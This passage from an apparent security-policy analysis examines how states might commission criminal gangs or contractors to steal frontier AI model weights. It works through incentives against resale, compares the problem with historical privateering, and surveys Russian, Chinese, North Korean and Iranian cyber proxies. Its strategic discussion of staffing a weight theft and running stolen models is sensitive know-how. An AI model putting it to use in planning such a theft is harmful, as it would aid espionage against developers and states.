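A sponsor of terrorism can learn from news reports that its agents have disobeyed. When Palestinian groups based in Jordan launched unauthorised attacks on Israel and landed hijacked airliners on Jordanian soil, the government knew about it, and in September 1970 it moved to expel them. If a gang secretly sells a second copy of a model's weights, its sponsor gets no such notice, because the files it receives are the same as if the gang had been honest.

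### Paying a thief not to sell twice

A simple contract shows how hard it is to prevent this. Suppose that the gang has delivered the weights and collected its fee, W. Let R now be the price it could get for a second copy, q the chance that the state detects the sale, and F the loss the state can then impose on the gang. If the gang is honest it has W. If it sells again it can expect W + R − qF. Honesty pays only when:

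qF > R

If a gang could resell the weights for $20 million and had a 20 percent chance of being caught, its loss if caught, F, would have to exceed $100 million to deter the sale. The fee, W, doesn't affect this comparison because the gang keeps it either way. Doubling the fee would attract more gangs to the job but wouldn't make them less likely to resell the weights.

The $20 million figure is invented. For comparison, the criminal with 26 gigabytes of stolen data hoped to get up to $2.5 million for it, though his files weren't a frontier model.

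| Chance that the state detects a second sale | Loss needed if the copy sells for $2.5 million | Loss needed if it sells for $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 million | $400 million |
| 20% | $12.5 million | $100 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $40 million |
| 80% | $3.1 million | $25 million |

The low rows are probably the realistic ones. A state could learn of a second sale by watching criminal markets, spying on the likely buyers or recognising the model in use. A careful buyer who runs the weights on closed machines would defeat most of these methods.

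If the state instead holds back an amount H and pays it only if it hasn't caught the gang reselling, a gang that cheats risks losing H as well as F, and the condition becomes q(F + H) > R. If the gang regards everything else the state could do to it as equivalent to losing $40 million, H would have to exceed $60 million. The state could eventually pay H, because within months newer models will reduce what anyone would pay for a second copy.

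However, the gang has to believe that the state will pay. Once the state has the weights, it could keep H and accuse the gang of cheating, and the gang couldn't sue either. If the gang thinks there is an even chance of payment, H is worth half as much to it, and the state has to promise more than $120 million. (Posting collateral with a neutral party is an old remedy for such distrust, and governments once required privateers to post bonds.) RAND estimates that a standard operation by a leading cyber state costs at most $10 million, so a state with good hackers of its own could fund at least six attempts with $60 million. A state without such hackers might still find the contract worthwhile.

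Some states might still be able to make F large enough, because people don't value prison or death in millions of dollars. A gang leader might well pass up $20 million if the sale carried a 20 percent risk of twenty years in a labour camp. A brutal government would probably have more trouble detecting the sale and reaching the seller than threatening a severe enough punishment.

A second sale of the weights would do the most harm to a state that needs the theft to stay secret for a long time, because the second buyer might reveal it.

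### Why nobody can verify a deletion

A state might try to avoid the problem by making the gang delete its copy. It could watch a gang member erase the disk, or take the disk and destroy it. Either would prove that the disk no longer holds the weights, but the gang could already have made another copy, identical to the first, without leaving any mark on the disk.

The usual technical checks can't rule out that the gang kept a copy. A digital fingerprint (a short code calculated from a file's contents) can confirm that the delivered files match those on the developer's server, but not how many copies exist. Searching the gang's computers might turn up a carelessly stored copy, but a sensible thief would encrypt it to look like random data and keep it somewhere the state didn't know about. It would be easy to hide, because a few terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive.

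The better course is to keep the gang from ever holding a readable copy. The state could supply a program that encrypts the weights inside the developer's network so that only the state can decrypt them. But anyone with enough access to run that program on the weights can usually read them directly, so the gang could copy them before running it. To be safe, the state's own people would have to control the machines during the copying. The gang would then supply little more than access, and the state would lose some of the distance from the theft that it hired the gang to provide.

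### Threats, favours and divided work

A state's leverage over a gang depends largely on where the gang's members live. If they live in its territory, the state can offer them a safe haven and threaten to withdraw it by arresting them or handing them over to another country. It can also make life hard for their relatives, which may work even when the hackers are abroad. Governments differ greatly in how able and willing they are to do these things.

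As Salehyan notes, a threat works only if the agent believes it, and punishing the agent can harm the principal too. Here the harm could be serious, because the members of the gang know that the state ordered the theft, and a defendant with nothing left to lose may say so. They could also store the evidence and threaten to release it if anyone is arrested. The state might therefore overlook a second sale, and a gang that expects this has less reason to fear punishment.

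The prospect of future jobs is a gentler means of control. Suppose that the state's work brings the gang a profit of $10 million a year, and that each year there is a 70 percent chance that the relationship survives into the next. The future jobs are then worth:

$10 million × 0.7 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ $23 million

That is well short of the $100 million needed above. If the gang had a 90 percent chance of surviving each year, the future jobs would be worth $90 million, which is almost enough by itself to keep the gang honest. The prospect of repeat business therefore gives a stable gang a much stronger reason to stay honest than a gang that is unlikely to last. That prospect is least effective when the gang has just stolen an exceptional model, because it may decide that it can afford to retire.

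The state could instead divide the work so that no gang ever has all the weights. A model with half its layers missing won't run, so if two gangs each took half of the files, neither would have much to sell unless it found the other. Salehyan describes a related method, in which a principal uses several agents who compete and expose each other's bad behaviour. But both gangs would need access to the same guarded storage, which doubles the chances of a mistake, and more people would know about the plan. It would be simpler to have one gang gain access and let the state's own team copy the weights.

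### Gangs that split or let in the police

All these arrangements treat the gang as if it were one person. RAND's description of a top criminal operation allows for ten people, and each of them can copy a file or talk to a friend. If each has a 5 percent chance of doing so while the weights are still valuable, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

The 5 percent is a guess, and a gang could lower the total risk by letting only two members near the files. But if a copy gets out, the state may be unable to tell who sold it. The state could threaten to punish every member, which would give them a reason to watch each other, but also to cover for each other.

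Schram (2021), in *Self-managing terror*, suggests a more hopeful possibility for the state. In his model, teams of diverse agents can discourage their own members from subversion through compromise, whereas most principal-agent research implies that a principal should pick the agents whose preferences are closest to its own. This mechanism probably wouldn't restrain a team of thieves, because they would all want a share of the resale money and so have little to compromise over. Mixing them with patriotic volunteers might work better, if the two groups could get along.

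When a gang breaks up, its members leave with their knowledge and any copies or tools they have kept. RANE cites Evil Corp, a group that Britain accused of carrying out cyberattacks on NATO countries for Russian intelligence. The group split several times, and RANE suggests that tools or intelligence supplied by the Russian services may have spread as a result. This is a plausible inference, not a documented leak. A former member who has fallen out with the others also has no future jobs to lose and may have moved beyond the state's reach.

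Infiltration by police would be even more damaging, because an informer in the gang could reveal who ordered the theft as well as where the copies were. Byman and Kreps suggest exploiting tensions between sponsors and their agents to harm both. Police could do something similar by posing as buyers of stolen weights, which might expose a gang that tried to sell a second copy. But this might also give the gang good reason to stay loyal to the state that hired it, if it suspected every other buyer of being a police officer.

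## Privateering as a precedent

For about six centuries, governments let private ships rob enemy merchants for profit, and they gradually worked out how to stop the captains from robbing everyone else. Most of their methods relied on openness, so they would be hard to copy if a state used criminal groups to steal weights in secret.

### How the system worked

A letter of marque was a government's licence to a private ship to capture enemy vessels and keep the proceeds. Both the ship and its crew were called privateers. *Cybersecurity and the Age of Privateering* (Egloff, 2015) dates the first English licences to 1243, when Henry III let private ships attack his enemies in return for half the profits. In peacetime, a merchant robbed by foreigners could get a letter allowing him to take goods of equal value from their countrymen.

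By the eighteenth century, privateering had become an investment business. Leeson and Nowrasteh's *Was Privateering Plunder Efficient?* describes investors who paid for a ship and crews who were often paid only if they captured something. Britain gave up its share of captures in 1708 to attract more privateers, though customs duties could still take 30 to 40 percent of a capture's value.

Congress set out the American privateering rules for the War of 1812 in *An Act concerning Letters of Marque, Prizes, and Prize Goods*. Each step in those rules addressed part of the principal-agent problem.

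1. **Licence.** The owners had to tell the government in writing who they were, where they lived, how large and well armed the ship was, and how many men it would carry. The government therefore knew whom it was hiring. The president could revoke the licence whenever he liked.
2. **Bond.** The owners and the captain promised to pay $5,000 if they broke the rules, or $10,000 if the ship carried more than 150 men. At least two guarantors with no stake in the ship had to back the promise, which gave them a reason to check the captain's character. The bond also covered damage to innocent parties, so the government had somebody on land to pursue while the ship was out of reach.
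3. **Capture.** The captain had to keep a daily journal, which American warships and consuls could inspect. A false entry could cost him $1,000, half of it payable to the informer. Privateers preferred rich cargoes to dangerous fights, so Congress offered $20 for each person aboard an enemy armed ship that a privateer of equal or lesser strength destroyed.
4. **Judgment.** The captain had to bring his capture, called a prize, before a court without first selling or unloading any of the cargo. This made it harder to hide an unlawful capture or cheat the investors. As Leeson and Nowrasteh explain, prize courts also required testimony from two or three of the captured sailors, so the judge heard from the victims.
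5. **Sale.** If the court approved the capture, the ship and cargo went to auction. The owners and crew divided the money as they had agreed beforehand, or half and half if they had no agreement.

A court that found a capture unlawful could return the ship and award damages, and a captain who had deliberately broken the rules could lose his bond and licence. Courts sometimes considered a privateer's earlier conduct too. In 1805 a British judge refused to award the *Anna* to the privateer *Minerva* because the *Minerva*'s crew had abandoned Spanish prisoners on an uninhabited island.

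The court made a modest bond much more effective. Let R be the value of an unlawful capture, q the chance that the court recognises it as unlawful, and F the penalty. The captain gets R only if the court makes a mistake, so he has no reason to try when:

qF > (1 − q)R

If the court recognised 80 percent of unlawful captures, the penalty would have to exceed only a quarter of the ship's value to deter them. A $5,000 bond would be enough for any ship worth less than $20,000, even without damages. A gang that resells weights is paid before anyone checks, so it keeps the resale price, R, even if the state later finds out. With the 20 percent chance of detection used earlier, the penalty would have to exceed five times R. Both percentages are invented, but a court that examined every prize would surely catch more cheating than a state watching for secret sales.

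### Private deals with the victim

Privateers could also make money without going to court. A captain might release a captured ship in exchange for a written promise of ransom, often keeping one of its officers as a hostage until the owner paid. This avoided the dangerous trip to port. During the War of 1812, fewer than a third of the American crews sent home with captured ships arrived.

Leeson and Nowrasteh argue that ransom made plunder less wasteful, because both sides avoided losses. Privateers ransomed 507 of the 3,386 British merchant ships they captured between 1776 and 1783, or about 15 percent. But a ransomed ship could go on to deliver its cargo, which the privateer's government presumably did not want. In 1756 France forbade its privateers to ransom ships until they had brought at least three prizes to port. In 1782 Britain barred its merchants from paying ransom, and in 1793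 it barred its privateers from taking it. Some British merchants were still paying ransom to American privateers thirty years after the 1782 ban.

A gang hired to steal weights would be just as tempted to settle with the victim, and the state that secretly hired it would be even less able to stop it from doing so.

### Attacks on neutrals and the return to piracy

Privateers often attacked neutral ships, sometimes with their government's encouragement. In 1758 Britain urged its privateers to attack neutral ships, mainly Dutch ones, that were carrying French colonial goods. So many people took up privateering that the insurers at Lloyd's complained, and the government set a minimum ship size to keep out the smallest operators. In 1780 Catherine II of Russia announced that neutral ships could trade with countries at war, except in contraband, and that she would defend this right by force if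 necessary.

Even a government that wanted to stay out of a war could lose control of its sailors. In *Outsourcing the Cyber Kill Chain*, La Rue cites American privateers who captured ships in defiance of George Washington's 1793 proclamation of neutrality.

Peace caused a different problem, because it left armed crews without lawful work. According to Egloff, privateers either joined the navy at the end of a war or turned to piracy. He cites Sir Walter Raleigh, who kept looting after England made peace with Spain and was eventually executed by James I. Piracy by Englishmen also hurt English trade. After English-speaking pirates attacked shipping in India, the Mughal emperor demanded that the English East India Company provide protection, and the company asked the Royal Navy for help. Britain eventually offered pirates incentives to stop, closed colonial markets for their goods and sent warships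 to destroy their bases.

Despite these failures, the controls may still have reduced abuses. Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, draws on historians of privateering to argue that abuses declined as governments required bonds and courts enforced the rules more consistently. That is plausible, but the controls restrained captains who broke their instructions, so they couldn't protect neutrals when a government's instructions themselves authorized the abuse.

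### The Declaration of Paris

At the end of the Crimean War in 1856, the powers meeting in Paris agreed to abolish privateering. They also agreed to protect enemy goods on neutral ships, apart from contraband. Britain and France had already given neutrals this protection during the war. Britain knew the protection would be hard to withdraw afterwards and wanted something in return. France was willing to give up privateering to make the protection permanent.

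Some British liberals considered privateering barbaric, but Britain also had strong practical reasons to abolish it. It had an enormous merchant fleet to protect and feared that the United States could turn its own merchant ships into raiders. Britain and France had the two largest navies and hadn't used privateers since the Napoleonic Wars. The United States refused to sign the Declaration of Paris because it depended on such raiders in wartime. But the signatories closed their ports to privateers, so even an American captain would have had to sail home to sell a prize.

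Egloff traces the ban on privateering to the unintended consequences of private violence. Those consequences surely mattered, but privateers had been causing trouble for centuries before the strongest naval powers decided they could do without them. This precedent suggests that a state would be most likely to give up criminal hackers once its own hackers were better and its companies had more to lose.

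### Hackers as privateers and pirates

Egloff compares the actors at sea with those in computer networks by how close each was to a government.

| At sea | Modern counterpart |
|---|---|
| Navies | Military hackers, intelligence services, police and their contractors |
| Trading companies with powers of their own, such as the East India Company | Large technology companies, such as Google and Huawei |
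| Privateers | Patriotic hackers and some criminals |
| Pirates | Other cybercriminals |

The same group can move between categories. Egloff would count the hackers who attacked Estonia in 2007 as privateers if Russia actively supported them, but as pirates if it only tolerated them.

Egloff also points out several differences between privateers and criminal hackers. Governments openly encouraged privateers to rob enemy merchants, whereas a modern state may ignore a group's crimes in return for the use of its skills. A privateer who attacked the wrong ship could be killed or captured, but a hacker can work from a country that will protect him. Egloff adds that criminals struggle to sell stolen intellectual property without a buyer arranged beforehand, and that ties to a state may solve this problem. This applies well to model weights, because few buyers could run a frontier model.

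Egloff thought states might lose interest in outside hackers as they built up their own forces, just as some had lost interest in privateers, and he expected collusion with criminals to decline. Ten years later, the Chatham House workshop found that proxies were no longer marginal, which suggests otherwise, at least so far. States with weak navies kept using privateers longest, which is consistent with Canfil's view that states with little hacking expertise have the most reason to hire it.

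### Where the comparison fails for weights

A privateer captain needed a letter of marque that he could show to others to prove he wasn't a pirate. *American Letter of Marque, 1812*, the licence of the schooner *Patapsco*, names the ship's four owners and gives its size, six guns and crew of 40. A state that hires a gang to steal weights wants no such document to exist, because it would destroy the deniability that the gang was supposed to provide. The state could ask the gang for a secret deposit, but no independent party would guarantee it.

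A captured ship also couldn't be copied. If the captain sold it elsewhere, he couldn't deliver it to the court, and if he sold some of the cargo, part of the hold would be empty. The rule against selling cargo before judgment has no useful equivalent for weights, because a gang can sell a copy and still deliver the full set.

Secret theft also has no equivalent of the prize courts that ruled on privateers' captures. These courts could settle disputes between captors and give buyers legal ownership, without which an honest merchant had little reason to buy. They could refuse to reward a second privateer for seizing a ship that had already paid ransom. A government buying stolen weights doesn't need legal ownership, and the gang's other copies would still work just as well after a court ruling.

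The trouble privateers caused after a war is a much closer parallel, since a gang keeps its tools and experience when the job ends. The state can keep employing its members, as navies did with some privateers, or accept that they will look for other victims.

### American plans to license private hackers

Several American politicians want to bring back letters of marque to fight cybercrime. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*, which would let the president commission private operators to seize cybercriminals and their property abroad. Uren (2025), in *America Wants to Hack the Planet*, predicted that the bill wouldn't pass in its current form, though he liked the idea of using private hackers in some circumstances. PolicySoup's page on the bill lists it as still in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs.

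Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett have proposed a similar bill, the Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act. It would let licensed hackers keep a percentage of what they seized but bar them from operating against American citizens or companies. Lee described the plan as "stealing from America's enemies at the direction of the president." The bill went to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, according to KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats*. *American Hackers-for-Hire Proposal Sparks Heavy Criticism* (Waterman, 2026) reported that a Senate committee approved a pilot programme for private-sector hacking in July 2026.

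In August 2026, the White House went further without a new law, issuing a memo that could allow companies to pursue foreign cybercriminals chosen by the government. Latina Lista's *New Trump Memo Would Let Private Companies Launch Cyberattacks on Foreign Criminals* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting, says that each company would need a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security and would have to put up $1 million, which the government could take if the company broke its commitments. The memo didn't explain how officials would choose targets or vet companies, and it gave the agencies two months to settle such matters. Hardy's *Missed the Marque* (2026) notes that the press quickly started calling the participants privateers, but they would work under contracts, not letters of marque, which only Congress can grant under the Constitution.

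Under all these plans, the government would authorise identifiable people to pursue criminals and would struggle to deny responsibility for what they did. By contrast, a state that tolerates theft keeps its distance from the thieves, demands no deposit from them and leaves lawful companies to bear the losses. The legal difference may matter less abroad. Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, expects authorised companies to break the law in almost any country where they operate.

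Licensed hackers could also be hard to control. Chris Wysopal, a security executive, warned that a company might take down a hospital's servers by mistake. A $1 million deposit would do little to deter a dishonest contractor who found something far more valuable on a criminal's server, such as a frontier model's weights.

La Rue favours giving American military contractors a larger role in hacking, but concedes that this may make the use of proxies seem more normal worldwide, including to governments that control their proxies less tightly. A government accused of sheltering thieves could claim to be doing much the same as the United States, even if its own hackers had no licence, no deposit and no instructions to leave innocent companies alone.

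## Commissioning a theft

A government that wants a frontier model's weights can use its own operators, hire a contractor, have a criminal gang carry out the whole theft, or use a gang for one part and do the rest itself. Britain and France had a similar choice between privateers and their own navies, and they gave up privateers once their navies had made them unnecessary.

### Four ways to staff the job

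A leading cyber state's own operators have the best chance of success. They can combine an ordinary break-in with wiretaps or a recruit inside the developer, and they have no other customers who might want a second copy. Their main weakness is that investigators know them well. According to *Hand and Glove* (2025), a study from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, Russia's hacking units are among the most closely tracked anywhere because indictments have named some of their members and leaders. If defenders recognise such a unit early, it may have to redesign an operation at great expense.

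A state can control a contractor more easily than a gang, because a contractor has an address, employees and a need for repeat orders. These traits also make a contractor easier to expose. It keeps invoices and has sales staff, and investigators who obtain its records may be able to name the agency that paid.

A state can get a gang to carry out the whole theft for little money by offering it protection instead, and the break-in looks like ordinary crime at first. But the gang is likely to attract attention, and each of its members could keep a copy of the weights. A state can also use a gang for only one part of the theft, without giving it access to the weights.

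| Who does the work | Chance of success | Chance of exposure | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own operators | Highest | Investigators may recognise their tools and habits | Strong | Up to $10 million for a standard operation, by RAND's estimate |
| Contractor | Good against ordinary targets, doubtful against a frontier developer | Staff and business records lead back to the client | Moderate | A fee, often only for results |
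| Gang, whole theft | Low, unless it is already close to the weights | Looks criminal at first, but members may talk | Weak | A fee or protection, plus the risk of leaked copies |
| Gang, one part | As high as the state's own team, or higher with good access | Two groups leave traces, but the gang may not know its client | Strong over the weights, weak over the gang | The state's own costs plus a small fee |

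These are judgments rather than measurements, and they assume the state has good hackers of its own. A state without them might well do better to hire a contractor.

Access is the part of a theft that criminals are best placed to supply. A broker can sell a login without knowing who the buyer is or handling the weights. SWP describes Void Blizzard, a Russian espionage group that specialises in buying stolen credentials and using them against ministries, defence companies and technology firms in NATO and EU countries. Dutch intelligence found that this makes the group hard to distinguish from other known Russian groups. That cover is fairly limited, because investigators can still tell that the attackers are Russian.

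Criminals could also launder the payments, or pass the stolen data through hijacked equipment in other countries to hide its destination. Such a relay is only as fast as its slowest link, so sending a terabyte could take days.

A gang might also stage a noisy attack as a diversion. This would be risky while the state's team was still copying the weights, because an alarmed developer might cut its outside connections. It would make more sense afterwards, when locking the servers could destroy the evidence of what the thieves took. In April 2020 a researcher at Sichuan Silence, a Chinese contractor, used a previously unknown flaw to attack 81,000 firewalls, and deployed ransomware to cover his tracks when he noticed that defenders were fixing the flaw. Such an attack could draw attention that a state planning a quiet theft would be unlikely to want. The US Treasury later said that the Sichuan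 Silence ransomware could have made oil rigs malfunction and endangered their crews.

### When a gang would be the best choice

Let S be the chance that the state's own operators get the weights, G the chance that a gang does, and x the share of the model's value that the state expects to lose because the gang leaks or resells it. If costs and the risk of punishment are the same either way, the state should prefer the gang only when:

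G > S / (1 − x)

The ten thieves in the earlier example had a 40 percent chance of at least one leaking a copy. If a leak would destroy all of the model's value to the state, x is 0.4, and a state whose own team had a 20 percent chance of success would need a gang with at least a 33 percent chance. If a leak would destroy only half the value, the gang would need at least a 25 percent chance.

A gang that had already reached the weights could easily have that advantage. So could an ordinary gang, if the state had few hackers or needed all of them for a war. A state would also find a gang more attractive if it expected much milder punishment for using one. But in most other cases, a state with a competent team would do better to buy the gang's access and have its own team steal the weights.

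### Russia

SWP describes the relationship between Russia's security agencies and its criminals as a kind of social contract. Under it, criminals who leave Russian targets alone and sometimes do a job for the authorities can rob foreigners without fear of arrest or extradition. Only 3.6 percent of the incidents traced to Russia in SWP's database hit targets inside Russia. The equivalent domestic share is about twice as high for China and more than eight times as high for the United States. Attacks inside Russia may be less likely to reach a European database, but some ransomware is also designed to avoid Russian targets. Ryuk, for example, often checks a computer's language settings and deletes itself if the system appears to be Russian.

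The protection a state gives criminals ends at its border. Roman Seleznev, who stole credit card data on a large scale, escaped a planned arrest in Moscow in 2009 because his contacts in the FSB warned him. Police arrested him in 2014 while he was on holiday in the Maldives, and an American court sentenced him to 27 years in prison. He was released in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

Russia's intelligence services have also given criminals specific jobs. In 2014 the FSB recruited Aleksey Belan, a hacker on the FBI's most-wanted list, to break into Yahoo and obtain credentials for at least 500 million email accounts. Later evidence comes mostly from leaked chats between members of Conti and Trickbot, two closely linked ransomware groups. SWP reports that Trickbot had been in touch with the FSB since at least spring 2021 about targeting government critics.

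*Dark Covenant 3.0*, an October 2025 report by the security company Recorded Future, adds several examples. A Conti member called Professor provided a list for Russian military intelligence to review, and his contacts in the SVR, the foreign intelligence service, wanted information about COVID-19. Conti supposedly targeted Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, for the FSB. In July 2020, Conti broke into Academi, an American private military company. The Russian government seems to have received files from that theft, but it is unclear whether the government had asked for them.

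Recorded Future lists "direct, tasking-level coordination" among its key findings, but in its detailed discussion it describes the evidence for tasking as anecdotal. The second description fits the examples better. The known requests were also fairly modest compared with taking terabytes from a guarded network. They show that Russian officers can ask a gang for something and sometimes get it. That is useful for buying access, but it doesn't show that the officers could manage a gang through a long, quiet theft.

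Russia has unusual power to punish gangs that disobey. In September 2024, American and European authorities moved against Cryptex, a cryptocurrency exchange, and UAPS, a payment system, which had both laundered money for criminals. About a week later, Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests in the same case and the seizure of $16 million. Recorded Future saw no comparable action against several senior Conti and Trickbot figures wanted by Germany. It concludes that Russia sacrifices money launderers when foreign pressure rises but protects hackers who supply intelligence.

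A gang that held stolen weights would therefore have good reason to fear the officers who had protected it, but it might also doubt their promises. Recorded Future mentions possible rivalries between Russian agencies, and a gang could pay one and still attract the attention of another. In *Take the bribe but watch your back*, Messieh (2024) discusses a security officer whom Russia imprisoned for taking bribes from cybercriminals, and interprets the case as an effort to maintain the state's protection racket rather than to stop cybercrime. Since an officer who shelters a gang can go to prison himself, the gang has a reason to keep a copy of the weights as insurance.

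Russia has skilled hackers of its own, so it doesn't need gangs for their expertise. Hackers in a Russian-linked campaign that constantly rewrote its malware attacked more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, according to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine*. They stole a software kit for a drone's computer vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. Anthropic found the campaign consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a group that the United States and Britain link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. A service that can do this has much of the patience needed to steal weights, though a drone supplier is probably much easier to rob than a frontier developer.

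A state may be shorter of people than of skill. SWP argues that the war in Ukraine has strained Russia's hacking units and made criminals more attractive as a cheap supplement. Some criminals also have helpers in places where Russian officers can't easily go. *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending 'agents' into US law firms* (Martin, 2026) describes thousands of messages, apparently from the Silent Ransom Group, whose members direct people inside the United States. The FBI had already warned that members of the group were posing as IT staff to gain access to computers in victims' offices.

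The messages also include a plan to recruit military personnel to spy on nuclear submarine forces. Recorded Future's news service, which published Martin's article, couldn't verify whether anyone had attempted the most extreme schemes, and the archive mixes real extortion with boasting. None of this shows that the Russian state gave the group orders. But a gang with people who can walk into an American office could offer a state physical access that a remote team can't.

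### China and i-Soon

China relies more on companies than on extortion gangs. SWP counts more than 100 contractors in a market that the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, helped to create. IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, says in a notice that this market gives the Chinese government "a layer of plausible deniability."

Anxun Information Technology, which does business as i-Soon, is the best documented of these contractors. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, unsealed in March 2025, charges two Chinese police officers and eight people who worked for i-Soon over hacking between 2016 and 2023. The company started in Shanghai in 2010, had more than 100 employees at times, and earned tens of millions of dollars in about 2021. Its managers hoped it would earn $75 million a year by 2025.

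Prosecutors allege that i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of the MSS and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, in at least 31 provinces and municipalities. It charged them roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and more to analyse the contents. It also sold hacking software and taught police officers to break into accounts themselves.

i-Soon did some of its work to order. In December 2016 Wang Liyu, a police officer in Chengdu, allegedly had the company take a New York newspaper's website offline. The following May he helped i-Soon get into the site by providing the username and password for its administrator account. In September 2017 Sheng Jing, an officer in Shenzhen, wanted to find the newspaper's readers inside China. i-Soon searched data from its earlier break-in and sold the police a spreadsheet of the readers' internet addresses.

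In other cases, i-Soon stole first and looked for a customer afterwards. In 2022 it broke into at least one email account at the New York State Assembly and offered the emails to several MSS branches. To interest them, it pointed out a message that members of a religious organisation banned in China had sent to an Assembly representative. Under the definitions used here, an agency that bought these emails would have bought the results of a theft, not commissioned one.

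A break-in could begin without a buyer and later become partly commissioned. i-Soon allegedly got into about 200 email accounts at a large American religious organisation and tried to sell access to them. At least one agency became interested and gave the hackers further directions. At i-Soon's usual rates, 200 inboxes would have cost between $2 million and $15 million, though an agency might have wanted only a few of them.

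i-Soon's many government customers also created a mild form of the resale problem. In February 2017, on police orders, it stole emails from the managing director of a Hong Kong newspaper and gave them to Wang. By May it had provided data from the same account to the MSS. This did China little harm, because both customers belonged to the same government. But contractors also had other customers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025) describes hackers who stole whatever they could and sold third parties the data that Chinese agencies didn't want. Nobody could count on such a company to treat a government order as exclusive.

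i-Soon did worse against better-defended targets. In October 2017 it emailed more than 100 accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, trying to trick employees into entering their passwords on a fake website, but failed. In May 2018 Liang Guodong, who had by then left the company, tried the same on about 63 accounts at the Department of Commerce and one of its agencies. He failed too, partly because the agency required a second proof of identity besides a password. A frontier developer surely protects its weights at least that well. The i-Soon case is therefore very good evidence of how Chinese agencies order and pay for hacking, but weak evidence that a company of this kind could steal a frontier model.

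Other contractors and freelancers seem more capable. The same set of charges covers Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, who allegedly hacked technology companies, defence contractors and universities for profit. Zhou used i-Soon to sell some of the data Yin stole. *Silk Typhoon Hackers Indicted* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report that investigators also tied Yin to the late-2024 break-in at the US Treasury, in which hackers got into at least 400 computers and took more than 3,000 files. Yin told a colleague in a message that he hoped breaking into a "big target" would earn him enough to buy a car. Someone with that motive would probably see a frontier developer as an attractive target even without orders from Beijing.

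The case most like a commissioned theft of research reached an American court in 2026. Xu Zewei worked for Shanghai Powerock, another contractor, and prosecutors allege that officers of the MSS and its Shanghai branch directed him, setting priorities and receiving updates on which systems he had reached. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese National Extradited Over Silk Typhoon Cyber Campaign* reports that he got into a Texas university's network in February 2020 and later received instructions to take the mailboxes of virologists and immunologists studying COVID-19.

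An agency could commission a theft of weights in much the same way, by waiting until a contractor had a foothold at a developer and then telling it which files to find. But mailboxes are small, so stealing them doesn't require the long transfer that stealing weights would. Xu was also part of a much more conspicuous campaign. An FBI official said in a statement published by the U.S. Department of Justice that the campaign had compromised more than 12,700 American organisations.

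No court has yet tested most of these claims. Yin, Zhou and the i-Soon defendants were still at large when the charges became public. Xu pleaded not guilty in April 2026 and insists that Italian police arrested the wrong man (Cluley, 2026, *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*). Still, the charges include dates, prices and officers' names, so using contractors hasn't given China much lasting deniability.

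China has little reason to hire a ransomware gang to carry out the whole theft. It has its own skilled intelligence services and contractors within its reach, and a foreign gang would be harder to control than either. The main exception would be a gang that had already found a way to reach the weights.

### North Korea

North Korea's government robs banks and cryptocurrency exchanges itself, so it does not need to hire criminals. Sanctions cut the country off from most ordinary trade, and hacking brings in foreign money. SWP cites an estimate that North Korean operators stole about $3 billion between 2017 and 2023, much of it from cryptocurrency businesses. The thieves include units of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's main military intelligence agency.

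Crime also funds state spying. Between 2021 and 2023 Andariel, a group linked to the bureau, extorted ransoms from American and South Korean healthcare organisations and spent the money on equipment. Investigators later found that it had used the equipment to hack government agencies, armed forces and companies that work on missiles, aircraft and uranium processing.

To steal weights, North Korea would probably use its own operators and hire outsiders for support. It already relies on helpers abroad when its IT workers get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The helpers, who often don't know whom they are helping, receive the company laptops and keep them online. SWP reports that these "laptop farms" exist in at least eight American states and in Europe. RAND's experts gave criminal groups the lowest possible score for placing their own candidate at a target, so North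 Korea may well be better at this than any gang. A frontier developer could block this method fairly easily by meeting everyone in person before giving them access to the weights.

Even a state that employs its hackers directly can't fully control them. In late 2024, some of the IT workers started threatening to publish stolen data when employers caught them. Mandiant thought they were trying to make money as they lost their jobs. An operator who made the same threat with a model's weights would reveal the theft just when the government most needed to keep it secret.

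### Iran

In Iran, the best-known cooperation ran in the opposite direction, with state-linked hackers giving ransomware groups access to victims' networks. The FBI, CISA and the US Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center described it in August 2024 in *Iran-based Cyber Actors Enabling Ransomware Attacks on US Organizations*. An Iranian group, which researchers call Fox Kitten or Pioneer Kitten, broke into networks and worked with affiliates of the ransomware operations ALPHV, NoEscape and RansomHouse. It helped them lock victims' systems and plan the extortion, and took a share of the ransoms.

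The same hackers stole sensitive technical data from organisations in Israel and Azerbaijan in support of the Iranian government. But the FBI thought that the government probably hadn't approved their ransomware work, partly because the hackers worried about officials monitoring their cryptocurrency transactions. The case is therefore better evidence of moonlighting than of Iran commissioning criminals. It also shows that some hackers who spy for Iran know people in ransomware groups, and Iran could use those contacts to buy access to networks or arrange a noisy attack.

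The Iranians also hid their location from their partners. A state commissioning a theft could hide its identity too, so that the gang couldn't identify it to the police. But an anonymous client can't threaten the gang with prison or offer it protection, so the state would lose most of its means of stopping the gang from selling the weights again. Iran would have little control over most of the gangs in question even if it revealed itself, because they live outside the country.

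### Which states could use the weights

Running one copy of a frontier model takes much less hardware than serving it to millions of people. The one-trillion-parameter model used as an example earlier needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes one byte. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has:

8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

That is just enough to load the model, with little left for the text it is working on, so two such servers would be more practical. Two would be enough for a small team of analysts or hackers. They would cost somewhere under a million dollars and smugglers could move them, so any of the four states could probably obtain them. Larger models would need more servers, but a government could still afford them.

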